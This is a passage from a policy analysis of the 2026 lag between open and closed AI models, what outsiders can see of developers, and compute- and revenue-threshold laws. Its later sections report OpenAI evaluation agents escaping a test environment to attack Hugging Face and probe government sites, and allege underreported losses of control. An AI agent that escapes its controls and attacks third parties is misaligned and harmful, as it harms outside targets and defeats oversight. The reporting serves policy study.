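Every figure in the table is a lag at release, so differing definitions can't explain the spread. Much of the spread probably comes from training for the tests. A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and the score then rises faster than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch also notes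 that open models tend to do worse on private tests. The leaders train for benchmarks too, but they have more business customers whose everyday use shows them what to improve.

Whether a benchmark is private only partly explains how far followers lag. V4 Pro's worst result in CAISI's tests was on a public benchmark of hacking puzzles, and ExploitBench is public too. Developers probably focus on the scores that customers look at, and Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Claude, which refuses advanced hacking requests. Leading firms have also had access to some private tests, which makes the followers' lag look longer than it is. OpenAI, for instance, has had access to part of FrontierMath.

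Bad hosting could lower the followers' scores unfairly. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to the model's developer, so they often rent an open model from another company, whose set-up may have faults that are hard to spot. This can't account for CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that its set-up reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond. Even so, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

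The indexes themselves also change. Meta's Muse Spark was 2.6 points behind the record at its release on Epoch's May scores, but 6.0 points behind on the September scores, because Epoch had recalculated the index. The difference equals about three months of progress. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scores 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leaders, while Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April and was 6 behind. Since K3.1 Pro is surely the better model, the index must have become harder, so these figures don't show that the gap doubled.

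All these lags are measured from public release, but the leaders often have a model for months before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. The leaders' advantage would be four to seven months longer if measured from the end of training, minus the time followers take between training and release. Only people who know about the unreleased model can use that extra time.

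Benchmarks may also miss what users value. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests only five weeks after Fable 5 came out, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to better software around Fable 5.

For general ability, six to eight months seems the most defensible estimate of the lag in 2026. CAISI's two evaluations, Epoch's stricter rule and the agent tests all give figures in or near that range, and the shorter estimates rely mostly on public tests or a generous definition of catching up. If the lag is longer, copying has to explain less of how followers keep up. In the lag formula, a lag of eight months instead of four raises the implied disadvantage in effective compute from twofold to a little over fourfold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have to make up a factor of only about two and a half by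 copying, instead of about five.

### Lags that haven't ended yet

All of these studies measure past lags, by taking an existing open model and finding the age of the closed model it matches. Policymakers usually want a forecast of when open models will match today's best closed model.

The two lags can differ widely, because a study can measure a lag only after it has ended. No open model in the July tests had reached ExploitBench's top milestone, so that lag was still growing and couldn't be included in any average. If followers copy easy abilities quickly and hard ones slowly, the averages will mainly cover lags on the easy ones.

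GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says the four-to-seven-month lag it found doesn't predict how long open models will take to repeat those jumps. Leading firms can also move ahead without a new product. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

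### Whether a constant lag means a constant gap

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability. When the follower is where the leader was L years ago, and the leader improves at a steady v points a year, the gap between them is

gap = L × v

On the ECI, a six-month lag was worth about 3 points before September 2024 and has been worth about 7 since.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. If the leader's horizon doubles every D months, it is 2^(L/D) times as long as the horizon of a follower L months behind, so the same lag means a larger gap when horizons double faster. For example, if the leader has a 16-hour horizon, a follower six months behind has a horizon of about nine hours if horizons double every seven months, but under six hours if they double every four.

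A lag can shrink while the gap in ability grows. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half. If, purely for illustration, the doubling time for hacking ability fell from eight months to four over the same period, the leaders' horizon would have grown from twice the followers' to 2.6 times.

A shorter lag doesn't show that followers have gained resources, either, because faster progress for everyone also shortens the lag in the formula. Interconnects says open models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That can continue whether the lag is four months or twelve.

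A growing gap matters most to a country or company trying to stay ahead of a rival. When a danger begins at a fixed level of ability, a wider lead helps against it only if defenders can use the leaders' models.

### What fits into the time available

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. With a lag of about six months, the fourth claim holds for quick technical responses but not for most legislation, unless the law is already in place when the leader reaches the dangerous ability.

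Epoch's October list includes a report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so users are exposed for the days or weeks before it reaches their computers. A general lag of six months gives them no extra protection, because an open model that can do this is already available.

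Low prices also help attackers, because they can afford more attempts. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Unlike the simulation, real networks have defenders who may notice failed attempts. But where an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, a follower's model becomes dangerous well before it is as reliable as the leader's, so there is less time to prepare than a comparison of average scores suggests.

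## What outsiders could see, and when

A six-month lag helps defenders only if they learn about a new ability near the start of those six months, which depends on what outsiders can see. Outsiders may know that a company builds advanced models without knowing whether it is training one now, what its latest model can do, or how its staff use unreleased models. The claim that developers are visible covers all four kinds of knowledge, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

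### Who built the model

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the ECI record between March 2023 and September 2026. Anyone who followed the field knew all three, and the companies that came as a surprise were behind them.

DeepSeek is the most famous surprise. Gul writes that hardly anyone had heard of it before early 2025, when it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. But DeepSeek had published V3's design, cluster size and chip-hours in December 2024, weeks before investors reacted. The surprise was therefore due more to inattention than to a lack of public information. A regulator with one person reading new technical reports would have known about DeepSeek before the stocks fell.

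Xiaomi's case is harder to dismiss. A free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 without a developer's name. According to The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s*, the model's profile page listed a trillion parameters and room for up to a million tokens of text at once, which resembled what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek's next model. When Reuters tested the chatbot, it described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same as DeepSeek's own chatbot. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had made it, but a week after the launch Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. Luo Fuli, who heads Xiaomi's AI team, used to work at DeepSeek.

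Several other Chinese developers launched models anonymously in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) lists some of them in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). Meituan's case comes from a Mozilla study, which the Japanese outlet @IT covers in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). The developer's name for the most recent launch in the table comes from BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm Revealed* (2026).

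| Anonymous name | Appeared in 2026 | Developer | When outsiders learned the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | Z.ai | After five days |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | Xiaomi | After a week |
| HappyHorse (video) | April | Alibaba | After several days |
| Owl Alpha | By June | Meituan | 30 June |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai | After about a week |

Some of these models were very popular before outsiders knew their origin. Owl Alpha processed 11 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in June, the fifth-highest total that month, and outsiders learned only on the last day of June that it was Meituan's LongCat 2.0. HappyHorse reached the top of a leaderboard for video models, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Two days after Ox Alpha appeared, *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's unnamed provider was keeping every prompt, so users didn't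 know who had their data.

Outsiders can sometimes work out who made a model. Users correctly suspected that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai because it split text into tokens and worded its error messages much as Z.ai's models do. With Hunter Alpha, people relied on its specifications and its description of itself, and guessed the wrong company.

Where the dates are known, the developers stayed anonymous for about a week at most. That delay would matter in an emergency, when officials need to know whom to call, but hardly at all for a register of developers. OpenRouter presumably knew whose models it was offering, and the developers eventually wanted credit. 极客公园 describes the anonymous launch as a way to get foreign programmers to test and publicise a model, and says that OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have used it too.

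These cases therefore don't show how long a developer could stay unknown if it wanted to. Kembery worried about what he called hidden models, which have dangerous capabilities but which nobody has reported, registered or licensed. A list of anonymous models whose makers later came forward can't include any of those.

### Watching the data centres

The few-firms picture also assumed that enormous data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI has done the most detailed public work to find these sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* said that the sites' true capacity and progress had been opaque until then.

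According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its search for data centres begins with leads from news stories, company announcements and social media. A New York Times article, for example, alerted Epoch to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Staff narrowed the location to Madison County, searched satellite images and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

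From above, an AI data centre can look much like a warehouse. Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then searches local permit databases. Operators normally need an air pollution permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Company statements and drone footage can fill in other details.

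Epoch next estimates how much power the computing equipment uses, which it calls IT power. It counts the cooling units and estimates from their type and size how much heat each can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner had bought by then. The number of chips follows from

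chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the servers and other computing equipment. For example, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would have about 57,000 chips if each chip used 1,000 watts.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Epoch's wider analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

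Coverage is improving. Epoch AI's database covered 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025, according to an Epoch estimate quoted in a Poliverso post. A year later, Epoch put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch has also looked at China, and its *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site.

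Other groups would have some trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies instead of publishing it.

### A building is not a training run

Outsiders can often tell in advance that a company will soon have far more computing power. They can see crews clearing land and putting roofs on data centres, which come online in stages over months or years.

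Outsiders can't tell when a developer starts to train a model. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the sites it tracks for experiments, training or serving customers. It also often doesn't know who uses a site, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies under secret arrangements.

Smaller sites are a bigger problem. Epoch warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and a trailing developer needs far less power than that. A rough calculation of the difference assumes 700-watt chips that each perform 300 trillion operations a second, Epoch's factor of 1.74, and a three-month run for Kimi K3 and Grok 4. For DeepSeek-V3, it uses the actual cluster.

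| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 | 2.5 megawatts |
| Kimi K3, upper estimate | 1.9 × 10^25 | about 8,000 | 10 megawatts |
| Grok 4, speculative estimate | 5 × 10^26 | about 210,000 | 260 megawatts |

A cluster the size of Grok 4's would be hard to miss, but one that could train Kimi K3 would take up a small part of a large commercial data centre, and satellite images wouldn't show what the cluster was doing. Outsiders can therefore detect the largest training runs, as Sastry and colleagues described, but not the training of every model near the frontier.

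### Training across many sites

Even the largest runs may become harder to pick out as developers spread them over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant data centres. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates the work.

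Companies have reason to spread training across several sites because one location may not have enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Each site can train its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then combine what the copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods can cut the communication between sites by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet speeds may be enough. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has said how far apart the centres were.

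Distributing a training run across sites wouldn't hide a large company's buildings, but it would make the run's size harder to work out, since an observer would have to know which buildings were working together. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud providers, none of which would see the whole run. Kryś and colleagues think providers would need to share information to detect this. In one internet-based run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so there was little regular traffic to notice.

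Decentralised training could undermine the few-firms picture more seriously, because there might be no company to identify. By mid-2025, start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 60 times as many. The start-ups' models also did worse on benchmarks than conventionally trained models of similar size, and no training system was yet fully decentralised.

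More recent work lets participants use weaker hardware. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides a model into blocks so that each participant trains only one and needs just a few gigabytes of chip memory. On a small text dataset, the model reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, but that test ran on a single chip. In simulations of slow connections, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on time. The method is promising, but these tests were too small to show much about how large a decentralised run could be.

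Decentralised projects have so far been easy to spot, because they rely on strangers' chips and so have to advertise. Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to keep building the most advanced models, since they can adopt any useful new method and will still have far more chips.

### What the models can do

Once a model is public, outsiders can learn a lot about it quickly. The British and American institutes published the results of their tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot announced the model. Hunter Alpha's users could test its abilities before they knew who had made it.

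Developers also publish their own test results, but these are often hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the compute used in the final training run. Most companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This omission is serious because the measured lag depends so much on which tests people use.

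The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. Part of the fall probably comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company submitted a report in 2024.

Companies scored in both years also did worse, which new entrants can't explain. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six, which the new indicators could easily account for. The Israeli company AI21 Labs is the clearest example of a real decline. In 2024 it disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but in 2025 it no longer gave a figure.

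Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders need these figures to calculate compute, so knowing who the leading developers are now helps them less in measuring what those developers build.

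Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot about a model's abilities even when its developer scores low on transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, but anyone could download and test their open-weight models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With a closed model, outsiders can usually test only the version the developer sells. If that version refuses dangerous requests, ordinary users can't easily find out how well the model could carry them out.

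### What developers do with unreleased models

Internal use is the hardest of the four to see. Leading developers often have a model for months before releasing it, and during that time their staff can use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Satellite images can't show this use, and public benchmarks don't yet include the model.

The transparency index covers a small part of the problem, namely which internal products use a company's flagship model and how the company divides computing power among its teams. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and the effects of that use. Even if a company got full marks on these indicators, outsiders wouldn't necessarily learn about a model it hadn't announced.

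This matters because a model can cause harm before release, and the developer may not be the first to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
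| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

The public knew about the attack for four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Detailed accounts appeared more than six weeks after the attack ended. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

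In the Hugging Face case, outsiders found out because another organisation was the target. They would have had no such clue if the agents had stayed within OpenAI's systems. The incident also makes the usual remedy of asking developers to report internal incidents seem weaker, because a company can't promptly report something it hasn't noticed.

Of the four kinds of visibility, the identity of developers has held up best. Regulators could have listed the leading developers with confidence throughout, though they would have added some followers late. Outsiders have also had a fairly good picture of what models can do, but usually only once a model is released. They can see the largest data centres long before a release, but they can't see the training runs inside them, and they have very little independent knowledge of how companies use their models internally. A rule that depends on when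 a run begins, how much compute it takes or what a company does with an unreleased model therefore has to rely mainly on the company's own records.

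## Laws that select developers by training compute or revenue

Governments have nevertheless adopted five major rules of this kind since 2023. All five select developers by training compute, and the three American state laws add a test of company size.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans, security of weights and safety-test results to the federal government | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
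| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
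| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests | Close to California's | Signed December 2025, amended 2026, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Close to California's | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted by July 2026, takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |

President Biden's order required companies to report planned training runs as well as finished models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month.

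The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Unless it does, Kembery points out, the developer alone judges whether a smaller model is safe to release. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they count as a systemic risk.

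California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) has two tiers. Any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, or has started to, must publish basic facts about each new model of that size and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, roughly every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for these larger companies, so it sets no fine for a smaller company above the compute threshold that ignores its duties.

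The company publishes both the framework and the reports on new models on its website. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU Act, under which developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

Illinois added the strongest check, an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must have one from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check the compute figures and internal practices that outsiders cannot see.

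### Which models fall on each side

The next table divides the compute estimates for five models by each threshold. A figure below 1 means that the model falls outside.

| Model | Multiple of the EU threshold | Multiple of the American states' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 to 1.9 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | 6.6 | 0.66 |
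| Grok 4 (speculative) | 50 | 5 |

Both thresholds miss R1 and Kimi K2.5, even though each model was probably only about four to six months behind the frontier when it came out.

Kimi K3 is a borderline case under the European compute threshold, because its estimated compute depends on how much training data Moonshot used. Even the higher estimate is less than a fifth of the compute threshold in the American state laws, so those laws probably don't cover Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of July 2026.

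The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance each earn far more than the law's threshold of $500 million a year, which applies to the revenue of a whole corporate group. The law would exclude them only if none of their models had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is likely but not publicly known.

It is easier to tell which American companies the laws cover, though not with certainty. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers SB 53 targets. Epoch estimates that xAI's models took more than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-5 may not have, although it set the capability record in August 2025. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any of its other models had exceeded the threshold, but a model below it wouldn't need a transparency report. Since the leading companies no longer publish their training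 compute, outsiders have to rely on them to say which models qualify.

### What a compute count leaves out

Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute every year, so models with that capability eventually fall below a fixed threshold. Reasoning models have sped this up. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small version of OpenAI's o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

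Training compute doesn't include the computation that reasoning models do while answering. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in a 2024 talk that the reasoning approach was like a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. That is surely far too high for most tasks, but even a tenfold gain would span the gap between the European and American thresholds. Running many copies of a model together has a similar effect, since a hundred copies of a small model sharing a task have the same training compute as one.

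It is also harder than it looks to decide what counts as training. When governments first proposed thresholds, developers spent about 99% of training compute on the first long stage. By 2025, observers put the later stages at 10–20%. SB 53 deals with this by counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other questions that its definition leaves open:

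- Does the compute used to generate artificial training data count?
- If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, when does training end?

Counting the compute for Kimi K3's nine teacher models could push it over the EU threshold, even on the lower estimate. Companies near a threshold have a reason to choose a counting method that keeps them below it.

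Distillation is harder still, because another company may have trained the teacher model. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. But that version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. DeepSeek's reported total for V3 and R1 was about $5.9 million, so by that figure the law would not have covered the best-known company accused of distillation. SB 53 has no clause on distillation.

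The fullest critique is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. She cited small recent models that outperform much larger older ones, and techniques that improve a model after training with little extra compute. She concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments used thresholds anyway, she preferred that they adjust them to each year's models and combine them with other measures of risk.

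I think Hooker was right about capability. R1 and K2.5 are the kind of models she had in mind, and a regulator that treated every model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as harmless would have made a serious mistake. Thresholds may still be useful, depending on what else a regulator does with them.

### A first filter that someone has to update

Heim and Koessler gave the main reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk and shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs. They proposed using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests and other evidence would then determine what follows. A developer can calculate compute before training starts and with little effort, and a small company can tell at once that the rule doesn't apply to it.

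An alternative to compute thresholds is to regulate any model with a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, warn that this would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would never learn that it had to comply. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the developer runs such tests.

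The weaker part of the reply is its assumption that someone will keep the threshold up to date. Kembery objected in 2024 that nobody had settled what evidence or procedure an update would need. A deeper difficulty is that whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose.

No single compute threshold can for long both catch the same capability and cover only the largest training runs. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and revises it two years later. The regulator would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to keep catching the same capability while efficiency improves threefold a year. But it would have to raise it to about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP to keep covering only the largest runs, which grow 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's median forecast. The second figure is about 190 times the first.

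California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so that they keep applying to models and developers at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that addressing this may require another law.

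The department can only recommend changes to the definition of a covered developer. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition, but amendments removed this power, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York has gone further towards letting a regulator act by itself. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules.

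The EU's rule is the most flexible. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a single model on grounds such as its benchmark results or number of users. Of the two rules in force in December 2026, the EU's is the only one that gives officials a way to cover a model like R1. For an open-weight model, though, they would have to act before release, because later designation can impose duties on the developer but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

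### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that regulation be triggered by characteristics of the developer instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The figure is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

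Their main argument is that many dangers don't come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology. They compare AI developers to banks, whose own procedural failures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating each product separately works better for drugs, which don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

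Regulating firms also avoids the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust their models, so a rule that applies to each new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. A company-wide rule can instead require regular reports on any major new capability, whatever the company calls the model that has it.

A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such an attempt to be obvious, because so few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier, and courts already know how to treat related companies as one. SB 53's rule on affiliates similarly groups related companies together.

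American state law has moved part of the way from compute thresholds to revenue thresholds. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. SB 53 kept the compute figure but reserved its heaviest duties for companies with $500 million in revenue. New York then amended its RAISE Act, replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

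But the state laws still use compute to decide which developers they cover, and revenue only to decide which of those have the heavier duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the same 10^26 figure from the final Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. It still has the problems of counting compute, though, and a company that stays below the 10^26 threshold doesn't have to comply, however much it earns.

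Revenue is also a worse measure than research spending for this purpose. A start-up could raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before selling anything. SB 53's penalties wouldn't apply to it until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, whereas a research-spending test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend enough. Revenue is easier to use, though, because accountants already measure it and nobody has to decide which projects count as AI research.

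Neither test deals with developers close behind the frontier. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, and would have to spend half of that on research in a single year to reach the example threshold of $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that firm-based rules could be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models. They favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using the best frontier models.

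### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first major test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was clearly the kind of company the law was meant for. But the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law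 covered the right company, but its reporting requirement was too narrow, so an attack that exposed a few datasets and hurt nobody was easy to leave out.

California sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, but under older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures.

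The most important allegation for judging SB 53 is about other incidents that OpenAI didn't report publicly. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these cases. If that is true, the public would not have learned of more than 50 incidents without the investigation. Many may have been minor, and a loss of control isn't the same as a successful attack. But even a confidential duty to report near misses would have given the state a record of them as they happened.

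No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, as well as $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be far larger. The court order probably still matters more to OpenAI than the money.

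SB 53's fines are small by the industry's standards. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 1% of the lowest estimate of what GPT-5's training run cost. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but by December 2026 it had held that power for only four months, too short to judge how well it works. New York and Illinois had nothing to enforce yet.

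Federal action could also reduce the role of the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a federal executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the Office of Emergency Services has approved it.

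### What rules for the leaders achieve when followers are close

These laws mostly produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. But it lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

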